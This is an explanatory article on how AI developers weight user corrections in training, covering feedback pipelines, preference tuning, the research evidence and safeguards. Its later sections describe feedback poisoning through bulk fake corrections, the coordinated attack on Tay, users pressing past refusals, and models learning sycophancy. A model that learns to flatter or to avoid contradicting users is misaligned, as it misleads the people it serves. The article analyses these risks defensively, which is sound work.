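# User corrections as privileged training signal: incentives, manipulation and safeguards

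## What a user correction is and how it changes a model

A user correction is a message, edit or flag in which someone using an AI model says that its output was wrong, with or without giving the right answer. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect corrections and train later versions of their models on them. A correction often counts for more in that training than an ordinary example, which makes it a privileged signal. Developers give corrections this extra weight because they point to faults that someone noticed. But the extra weight also gives people a motive to submit false or exaggerated corrections, and it can train a model to avoid complaints without answering any better. Developers can guard against these problems with records of where a correction came from, human review, agreement between reviewers, and limits on how much one user's corrections count.

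### From one message to a new version

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole. The chatbot answers 1912, and the user replies that it was December 1911. The chatbot apologises and gives the right year. At this point the user's message is just part of the text the model is working from, and the model itself has not changed. Some weeks later the company releases a new version that answers 1911 to everybody. Between the user's message and that release, the company logs, filters and labels data, trains the new version and evaluates it.

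Whether a company can train on a correction may depend on what the user clicks. ChatGPT users can opt out of training, and OpenAI then excludes their new conversations. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company can still train on the entire conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar provision: when someone who has turned off activity-saving sends feedback, Google collects it along with the last 24 hours of chats, and may use both to improve its models. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it. These exceptions don't cover a correction that the user types into the chat without clicking a feedback button. Submitted feedback is therefore privileged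 even before anyone decides how much weight to give it, because it can be used for training when the same person's ordinary chats can't.

Next the developer has to find the corrections among everything else that people type, which is hard. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) prompted a language model to pick out feedback in conversations that one of them had already labelled by hand. The model returned 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 real cases. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to label every user message in a conversation. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback, but it found only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback. Both teams used older models, and newer ones probably do better.

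Filtering also removes corrections that are right for one person but wrong for everyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each piece of feedback applied to all future users who asked the same question, and 47.9% passed. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of 165 sampled verdicts. The Amundsen correction would pass this test. Companies also filter for privacy. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* describes automated tools that remove or obscure sensitive data.

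At the labelling step, someone decides what the answer should have been. Google's reviewers judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later answers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI has contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. In such a pipeline, the model may never train on the user's own words. The complaint leads a reviewer to the bad answer, and the reviewer writes the text that the model trains on.

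OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the remaining steps in unusual detail. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before general release, the company puts a candidate version through automated tests, hands-on testing by staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. The loop can run much faster. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, completes it in about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

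Companies publish little detail about how the steps fit together, but Kongsilp (2026) built a miniature version in *Learning through Discernment*. A small model attempts 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. A separate, fixed model uses the user's reaction to score each attempt 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong), 0 (wrong) or "unclear". The small model trains on the accepted attempts that night, and is tested at regular intervals on tasks it has never trained on.

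### Corrections, ratings and hints

A rating is a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. It shows the developer how good an output was but not what was wrong with it. In practice, a rating can easily become a correction. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes how a user clicks "Good response" or "Bad response" and can then pick a reason and write a comment. The click alone is a rating, but adding a comment such as "Amundsen got there in 1911" makes it a correction.

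Users file abuse reports to get a company to deal with harmful or unlawful content, which may be accurate. Google has a separate route for legal complaints, though "Offensive / Unsafe" is also one of the reasons users can give for a bad rating. Paid annotators follow instructions to label outputs that someone else selected, and their employer can check the work, whereas users volunteer corrections and choose what to correct and when.

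Implicit feedback is user behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, from which a developer infers that an answer fell short. The user has not said that anything was wrong, and the inference can be mistaken. Someone who rephrases may only be fixing a typo in their own question.

Most later work uses the scheme of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who in 2024 sorted conversational feedback into four negative kinds and one positive. They took 300 conversations from a public collection, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

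| Kind of feedback | Typical wording | Cases (of 101) | Is it a user correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | No, implicit feedback |
| Make aware with correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | Yes, and it gives information about the fix |
| Make aware without correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Yes, but it gives no fix |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | No, implicit feedback |
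| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 | No, praise |

By this count 31 of the 101 cases were corrections, and 18 of those helped to show what the answer should have been. It is a small sample, and it comes from a site that people visit largely to test chatbots. The boundaries are also somewhat soft. When two of the authors Liu and colleagues labelled the same conversations with this scheme, their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Their paper uses "implicit feedback" for all five kinds, since nobody pressed a button. That seems too broad: "that's incorrect" is about as explicit as a complaint can be.)

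Corrections also differ in how much information they contain. In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote feedback at three levels: that the answer is wrong, what is wrong with it, and how to fix it. In the Amundsen example, these would be "wrong", "you have the wrong year" and "1911, not 1912". Only the last contains an answer the model could be trained to give.

### Preference tuning

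Much of this data reaches the model through preference tuning, which is training that makes a model likelier to give outputs people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

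$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%; if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers in place of people, and training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original version.

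Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It keeps the formula but replaces *r* with a measure of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer, compared with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. Raising the winner's score then means raising its probability directly. DPO still needs pairs of answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which takes single answers marked good or bad, the form in which thumbs data arrives.

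A correction fits all of these, and it gives more information than a thumbs-down. From the Amundsen exchange, a developer can build a pair in which the answer with 1911 is preferred to the answer with 1912. Kongsilp's system builds its pairs similarly. On shopping tasks, a rejection triggers a second attempt, and if the system reads the user's reaction to that attempt as approval, it marks the second attempt as preferred to the first. A thumbs-down alone indicates only that the first answer was bad. Training on it makes 1912 less likely, but the record contains no evidence for 1911 over 1910.

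### How a correction comes to count for more

The simplest way to privilege a correction is to give it a larger weight in training. Kongsilp's system instead uses weights to discount feedback. A reaction scored 80 counts half as much as one scored 100, and an unclear one is given no weight. Developers also use weights to balance the data. In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that if bad examples outnumber good ones ten to one, each good example should carry 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. In the large set of feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted from chat logs in 2024, negative feedback was about 15 times as common as positive, so the same rule would give each thank-you more weight than each correction. The KTO paper does suggest tilting the balance towards bad examples where avoiding harm matters most.

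A developer can instead give user feedback its own reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how likely users are to give an answer a "love", a heart-style reaction. Training then combines this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. When feedback has its own signal, its influence depends on how heavily the developer weights that signal against the others, and changing the weight changes the effect of every user's reaction at once.

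A correction has more influence when it supplies the reference answer, the text that training treats as right. This happens naturally when people edit a model's draft, as they do with writing and coding assistants. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to train on such edits. The edited text can serve as an answer to imitate, as the preferred text in a comparison with the original draft, or as the basis of a reward.

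*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to derive a training target from a complaint that contains no rewritten answer. In one example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user objects. The method gives the model the same question with the objection attached and measures how the probability of each word in the original reply changes. It penalizes words that became less likely, such as the padding after "YES", and reinforces words that became more likely. The user's message, as the model interprets it, sets the direction of the change without a rating, reward model or reviewer in between.

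User feedback can also influence whether a model is released. The "love" predictor was also used to estimate in advance whether a changed model would please users more. OpenAI likewise counts thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices from user trials when it decides whether to launch a model. When the same signal both trains a model and helps to approve it, the approval test can miss errors that the signal introduced in training. A full veto would give feedback more power, for instance through a rule that no version ships if it repeats an error users have reported. In 2025 OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, but those decisions would be based on its own measurements and testers' judgement.

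### The weighted loss and influence share

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. With weights, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on record *i* and wᵢ is the weight of that record. Doubling a record's weight has the same effect on the sum as including the record twice. A user's influence share is the fraction of the total weight that comes from that user's records, and the same definition works for a group.

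One person's influence on training depends on how few people write corrections as well as how much each correction counts. Suppose a training set has 10,000 ratings at weight 1 and 100 corrections at weight 20, for a total weight of 12,000. If one person wrote 50 of the corrections, that person supplied 0.5% of the 10,100 records. Those 50 corrections have a combined weight of 1,000, so the person's influence share is 8.3%. If each correction had weight 100, it would be 25%. As the weight grows, the influence share approaches 50%, which is the person's share of the corrections alone.

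The share measures what goes into training, and the effect on the model can be larger or smaller. Fifty corrections that all push the model in the same direction add up, while thousands of ratings on unrelated subjects partly cancel out. Some training methods also reduce the effect of certain records. Under KTO, an example has almost no effect once it is extremely easy or extremely hard for the model to fit. If corrections feed a separate reward signal, a person's share is roughly their fraction of the corrections multiplied by that signal's fraction of the total reward. Someone who wrote half the corrections behind a signal that makes up a tenth of the total reward therefore has a share of roughly 5%. To calculate any of these figures, a developer must know which records have the same author, and de-linking feedback from user IDs can remove that information.

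### Weights, memories and written instructions

"Weights", in another sense of the word, are the large set of numbers that determine a model's output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts these numbers slightly and does not store copies of the training text. Because all users share the same weights, a change to them reaches everyone who uses the new version and may shift answers on other subjects too.

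Many products also keep memories, which are notes or past chats that the software adds to the model's input when the same user returns. If the person who corrected the Amundsen date gets the right year in a new chat the next day, a memory is the more likely explanation, and other users will still get 1912. Google's notice describes memory and saved instructions as ways to personalise Gemini for one person, who can delete them.

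Written instructions from the company fall between a correction made within a conversation and one trained into the model's weights. The developer places these instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. Adding a line affects all users at once without any training, and the developer can remove it just as easily. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to contain the trouble with GPT-4o, then needed about 24 hours to restore the previous model. A developer can't delete a correction from the weights separately. To undo it, the developer has to return to an earlier version, which also discards the update's other improvements, or train the model again.

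## The argument for giving corrections extra weight

Since nobody can delete a single correction from a model's weights, a developer needs a good reason to let corrections count for more than other data. The usual reasons add up to an argument with four premises:

1. A correction carries information that the developer can't get elsewhere.
2. Correcting takes effort, so the people who do it are mostly sincere.
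3. The errors of many users cancel out.
4. Training on a correction changes only what the user corrected.

The evidence is best for the claim about information, and it gets thinner down the list.

### Does a correction carry information the developer lacks?

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much a correction helps a model repair its answer. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about code and maths, with good answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model planted four kinds of errors in the answers. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. A repair model then tried to improve each answer, once with a message explaining the fix and once without.

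Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger of two repair models, fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without the message and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. On a subset of the questions, a bare statement that something was wrong added 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. In a further test using 1,000 complaints from real conversations, success rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

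The figures for real complaints are weaker evidence than they look. There was no list of right answers, so a judge model checked whether each repaired answer did what the user had asked for. Reading the complaint gives a repair model an advantage on that test, whether or not the complaint was right. When a person checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. In the planted-error experiment, every complaint was true because the model that planted the error also wrote the complaint. The study therefore shows that models can make good use of a true correction, but it doesn't show how often real users are right.

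It also found that the models developers use as judges often fail to prefer a corrected answer. The team picked out cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. On real complaints, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini's repairs and 54% for Qwen's. Otherwise it called a tie or chose the answer that was still wrong, and it seemed to be swayed by style. Judges also did worse on errors they couldn't repair without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the error unaided, but in 72.2% where it had needed feedback.

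This supports the premise quite well. If a model has the same blind spots when it judges as when it writes, a developer can't replace users' corrections by asking the model to check itself, but could still hire experts or run the code. Feedback helped the stronger repair model less, so its value may shrink as models improve, at least for errors of fact and logic.

A more capable model still lacks information about what a user wanted but didn't say. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark built from real failures, factual errors make up 6.8% of the cases, while verbosity and formatting make up 34.7%. When assistants tried again, an automated judge accepted 55% of their answers in the factual cases and only about a third in the others. Much of the information that only users can supply is therefore about taste.

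### Learning from the user's next message

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models repair answers but didn't train them on the results. Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on what users said next, using the method illustrated by the "is water wet?" example. The method starts from three pieces of text: the conversation so far (*x*), the model's reply (*y*) and the user's next message (*o*). In the Amundsen example, *y* is the reply that gave 1912 and *o* is "it was December 1911".

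As in that example, the software measures how *o* changes the probability of each token in the old reply (a token is a word or part of one). The training signal for token *i* is the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to a token, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. Suppose "1912" has a probability of 0.6 before the model sees the objection and 0.06 after. The ratio is one-tenth and the signal is about −2.3, so training makes "1912" less likely at that point. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a signal of about +0.7. If the user simply changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

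The team trained several small models on 14,000 conversations, with about 50,000 exchanges in total, from WildFeedback. WildFeedback is a selection of the roughly 3% of chats in the public WildChat collection where users showed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. For comparison, the team also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before training | After feedback-rich chats | After random chats |
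|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the feedback-rich chats beat the random ones on every test. This is the closest thing here to direct evidence that conversations with complaints deserve priority. Results for other models were less consistent. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding.

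Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the satisfaction of whichever user is talking to the model. If that user is mistaken or wants something harmful, the model learns that too, and the team acknowledges that the method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. A personal assistant should adapt this quickly, but doing so is a hazard when everybody shares the same weights.

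### Mixed results from training on complaints

Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in July 2025. They first retried Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 method, preference tuning on users' praise and complaints, with two small models. Mistral-7B improved or held steady. Vicuna-7b barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and got worse on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests.

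They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from the question alone or after reading the complaint, and trained the two small models on the results. With data from WildChat, the models scored higher on MT-Bench when GPT-4o-mini had read the complaint than when it rewrote from the question alone (6.86 against 6.38 for Vicuna, and 6.32 against 5.77 for Mistral). They scored lower on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0 for Vicuna, and 31.8 against 51.7 for Mistral). One explanation the team offers is that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

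Praise was also unreliable. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. Training a model to get more of that praise would teach it to comply with such requests.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked whether feedback helps to repair the answer it was about, while Liu and colleagues asked whether training on repaired answers improves answers to other questions, so both could be right. Liu and colleagues also set a higher bar, since a complaint had to add something to what a stronger model could write without it.

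Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame biased judges for the earlier negative results. That explanation fits one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons well. A scoring model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, and only 19% of the time when it couldn't. But nobody has tested whether biased judging also explains the drop on WildBench, and GPT-4 judged both WildBench and MT-Bench, where scores improved.

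Studies partly disagree about which conversations to train on. Kleine Buening and colleagues got better results by training on feedback-rich chats than on random ones. Liu and colleagues found that, on WildBench, training on questions that had drawn complaints worked no better than training on random questions, at least when the rewritten answers ignored the complaint. Perhaps complaints help only when training uses what they say. None of these studies varied the weight given to corrections, so even the favourable results don't show how much extra weight would be right.

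### Who corrects, and are they sincere?

Most people who get a bad answer don't complain. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were plainly visible. Many of the conversations ended after one question, but even in longer ones half of the failures were silent. They argue that the pattern persists with newer models, but they tested this by putting new answers into single-question conversations, where the user had no later message in which to complain.

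Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 49.7%. In about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all conversations, the user tried to repair the problem directly by correcting the model or supplying something it lacked. Users often contributed to the friction. In 42% of the cases with friction, a vague request and a misreading by the model made each other worse, and in another 19% the problem started with the user. The percentages are approximate because Claude labelled the conversations, and the researchers checked each of its labelling instructions on only ten conversations.

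Programmers object much more often. In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents and found that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns. These developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical, but it's also hard to miss a failure when code won't run.

Feedback buttons get far less use. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 developers using a coding chat tool rated only 0.6% of turns. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, with 10 to 30 times as much feedback on some groups of requests as on others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that users who rate Claude's answers are a self-selected group and may mostly rate answers that are notably good or bad. In user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some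 people with a serious problem skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting.

People may also correct a model less often when its mistakes matter more. Shao and colleagues found that users were less likely to criticise or rework Claude's output on the highest-stakes tasks than on tasks one step below. According to Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index*, users are 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produces something finished, such as an app or a document.

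Most users who do correct a model are probably sincere. Shao and colleagues traced only 0.6% of friction to adversarial intent, although Anthropic had already removed the conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5%). They also describe users who tried to get past a refusal with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. An automated filter may not distinguish an objection to a refusal from any other correction.

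Sincere people can still be wrong, however. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at WildChat conversations where the model had challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether the model was right made much less difference. In an exploratory analysis, users pushed back against 19% of the challenges that another model judged correct and 24% of those it judged incorrect. With a different judge on a smaller sample, the gap was wider, at 14% against 27%.

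The argument from effort also assumes that the reward for correcting the model stays the same when corrections get more weight. Sincere users get a better answer right away, so they would type the correction even if the company never trained on it. Someone who wants to change the model is rewarded only through training, so their reward grows with the weight, while typing "that's wrong" takes them the same few seconds as it takes a sincere user. Raising the weight therefore brings in few extra sincere corrections and makes false ones more worthwhile. Experiments with poisoned feedback, covered in the next section, show how few false corrections an attacker needs.

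### Do the errors cancel out?

Errors cancel when they are independent. Suppose each of *N* people makes an error with two parts: a part *b* that they all share, and a personal part that varies with a spread of σ. The average of their corrections is then off by

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 10,000 people, the personal part shrinks to a hundredth of its original size, while *b* stays the same. If 10,000 users believe astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon and correct a model that denies it, collecting more corrections only makes the false answer look better supported.

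Huang's results suggest that dislike of being contradicted is one such shared error. A model trained on many users' objections could learn to contradict people less, even when they are wrong. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* suggests that users also misjudge exchanges that may undermine their own judgement. They tend to view these exchanges favourably at the time, but tend to rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on the advice. Feedback collected during these exchanges would contain the same error from many people.

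Experiments with simulated users can hide this problem. Huang's main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back against 21% of the challenges judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, so its pushback was far more accurate than that of the real users. Some other simulators reacted to disagreement more like people. Still, results from set-ups like Kongsilp's, where one model plays the user, may make user feedback look more reliable than it is.

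Extra weight also leaves fewer people to average over. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for how many equally weighted records a weighted set is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the earlier example, 10,000 ratings have weight 1 and 100 corrections have weight 20. If all of them bore on the same question, their errors would average out only as well as those of 2,880 equally weighted records. In practice, the records are spread over thousands of subjects, and an obscure subject may have a single correction, with nothing to cancel its error. A later section covers how far a limit on each person's weight can help.

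### Does training change only what the user corrected?

An example from Kleine Buening and colleagues suggests otherwise. A user asks for a friendly email to a teammate, then asks for a formal version. The training signal turns strongly negative on words like "Hey" and "Quick", and the team notes that the model will write more formally when the user needs help with work emails in future. But the first draft did what the user had asked. If other users share the model's weights, one person's change of mind makes their emails slightly more formal too.

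A single message may call for several changes, some of which should apply more broadly than others. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and sort them by what a fully valid answer to the original request would need. A part is a "Fix" if every valid answer must have the property the user mentions, and a "Spec" if only some valid answers would have it. A part that gives no usable direction is "Null". In their example, a factual correction is a Fix, a request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and an unrelated request for a poem is Null.

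Their system trains the model's default behaviour only on Fixes and penalises drift from what the model would have written without the feedback. A separate component learns when a Spec applies. This is a sensible way to keep one person's tastes out of the default, and Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks. But the model sorts the feedback itself, so it could still classify a convincing false correction as a Fix.

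A more complete correction can cause more side effects. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with a method closely related to Kleine Buening and colleagues'. Instead of a user's message, the model saw either a full reference solution or a step-by-step critique that copied its correct steps and changed the wrong ones. The full solution produced a negative signal on almost every token, even when the model's reasoning was correct, because the solution was worded differently. The critique concentrated the signal around the error. On a test of only 30 problems, the model trained on critiques got 35.8% of its attempts right, compared with 30.6% for the model trained on full solutions.

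This counts against treating a user's edited text as the reference answer. A user who rewrites a whole paragraph to fix one date also gives the model dozens of changes in phrasing to learn from. Changes in style are fairly mild, but training on a narrow set of answers can also alter a model's general behavior, as discussed in the section on keeping corrections of fact from changing values.

### Priority for investigation or weight in training

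A developer can favour corrections by investigating them sooner, which involves reproducing the answer, checking the user's claim and looking for the same error elsewhere. The developer can also give corrections more influence on the model's weights.

Developers have good reason to investigate user corrections if complaints lead to real faults more often than a random search would. The evidence makes that likely, and if the user is wrong, the developer has only lost some time. Giving corrections extra weight in training also requires that users are sincere, that their errors cancel out, and that the change does not affect unrelated behavior. If any of these conditions fails, the mistake reaches everyone who uses the new version.

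The obvious objection is that if users attempt repairs in about a quarter of conversations, no company can have people check them all, and automated judges miss many genuine fixes. Investigation would have to rely on sampling, and some good corrections would wait a long time. It would also be biased, because reviewers who only follow complaints never see the failures that nobody complained about. A developer would need to check some conversations without complaints too.

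Extra weight is easier to defend when the change affects only the person who asked for it, since that person's satisfaction is then the goal. It is also reasonable when there is evidence for the correction beyond the user's word, such as a failing software test or a reliable source. In the Amundsen case, a reviewer can look up the date and confirm that 1911 is right, which justifies the extra weight regardless of who sent the correction.

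## Mistaken, fake and strategic corrections

A reviewer who looks up the date of Amundsen's arrival learns whether a correction is true, but not why someone sent it. The motive matters because reviewers can't check every correction, and because people can use even true corrections to push a model in one direction.

A mistaken correction is sincere but false. For example, if a model says that Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1911, a user who confuses him with Robert Falcon Scott might "correct" the year to 1912. Scott arrived about five weeks after Amundsen, in January 1912.

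A correction is fake if its author doesn't believe it or passes it off as coming from several people. Someone who submits 1912 knowing that the date is wrong is making a fake correction. A fake correction can also be true, as when someone submits the right date from fifty accounts, so the developer thinks that fifty people noticed the error.

A strategic correction reflects a real preference, but the user exaggerates, selects or times the correction to move the model further. For example, an admirer of Scott might find the model's answers about polar exploration slightly too favorable to Amundsen and report them all as badly biased.

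It is sometimes hard to tell an exaggerated correction from a fake one. A reasonable test is whether the author would still object if the objection could not affect training. The admirer of Scott would, in milder words, but somebody who submits 1912 as a prank would have nothing to say. A correction can also be both mistaken and strategic, as it would be if the admirer were wrong about the slant.

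### Why the remedies differ

Developers can deal with mistaken corrections by checking them against a source, a software test or an expert's knowledge. Investigating the sender helps much less, because these corrections come from real people having real conversations. Punishing the sender would do harm. If people lose access to the feedback button for confusing Scott with Amundsen, other users will stop submitting corrections they are only fairly sure of, many of which would have been right.

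Looking up the answer catches fake corrections about dates as well as mistaken ones, but many corrections have no answer to look up. If fifty accounts complain that the model's replies are too long, the developer needs evidence about where the complaints came from to tell whether fifty people really think so. Once a developer has established that someone submits fakes, it makes sense to distrust everything else from the same source. Doing the same after an honest mistake would waste good information.

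A strategic correction can pass both tests: the author is a real person, and the complaint may be justified. The developer can still make the strategy less rewarding, by limiting how far one person's corrections move the model or by ignoring whatever is easy to inflate, such as how angry a message sounds. (The section on how much weight one user should have covers rules under which exaggeration gains nothing.)

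A developer who mistakes a strategic correction for a fake and deletes it loses a real complaint. If the developer instead treats a stream of fakes as honest mistakes, they will check them one at a time while the person submitting them writes new ones in seconds.

### Three hard cases

A patients' group might believe that a chatbot understates a drug's side effects and ask its members, in a newsletter, to say so. If 2,000 of them send the same correction, none of the corrections is fake, because each comes from a different person who believes it. Whether they are mistaken depends on the drug's actual side effects. Their number is poor evidence either way, because the members all relied on the same newsletter, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. The developer should treat the campaign as one well-publicised claim and check it once.

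The number of members making the correction would count for more if they wanted something that is up to them, such as for the chatbot to stop calling them "sufferers". Two thousand people would then really hold that preference, although patients outside the group might not. Even if no member is acting strategically, the organiser may be, by choosing the issue and the timing. Members who paste in the newsletter's wording without ever having asked the chatbot about the drug are submitting something close to a fake correction. They may believe the medical claim, but they are reporting a failure they never saw, and the developer will count it as another error by the model.

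A company that submits only true corrections is a harder case. Say a chatbot makes 20 errors about a company's kettles, 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable, and the company corrects only the unfavourable ones. Every correction passes a fact-check and the chatbot becomes more accurate, but all the remaining errors favour the company.

By the definitions above, these corrections are strategic because the company selected them. Since they are true, the sensible response is to accept them and then check other answers about the same kettles for errors that nobody reported. If the company's staff pose as ordinary customers, the corrections are also fake, even though they are true. The difference between manipulation and marketing can depend on who is describing it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, compared groups that plant false stories for AI systems with companies that try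 to improve how AI systems describe their brands. Depending on your perspective, Ford said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

In the last case, a user calls a clumsy answer "dangerously wrong" because three polite complaints changed nothing. This is also a strategic correction, but the developer is partly responsible for it. Automated filters miss a lot of feedback, and if they pick up strong language more often than mild language, users will learn to use it.

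Exaggeration also harms other users. Once many people call small faults dangerous, the word no longer helps the developer find dangerous answers, and people who still report small faults mildly are even less likely to be heard. It would be better to pick up mild complaints more reliably and judge how serious a fault is from the answer itself. Banning people who exaggerate would not fix the problem.

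### Documented attempts and their motives

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but also one of the least informative. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company said it had expected Tay to learn and improve through more interaction. Instead, a group of users mounted what Microsoft called a coordinated attack. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust, according to the BBC's *Tay*, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

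Microsoft blamed a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, did not explain what it was, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned from these users and how much it was only responding to what they had just typed. The users' motive seems to have been mischief. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups beforehand, but people who agree to help with a test don't usually behave like people who want the product to fail.

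Marking a Gmail message as "not spam" is a user correction in the strict sense, because the user is saying that the spam filter's output was wrong. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

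Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked, but the attempts show that people will submit fake corrections in bulk when they expect to profit from the training. A spammer gains nothing from getting one message through, but a small shift in the filter could help every later message. Bursztein also warns people who build such systems against privileging corrections by giving too much weight to the errors that users report.

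In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless.

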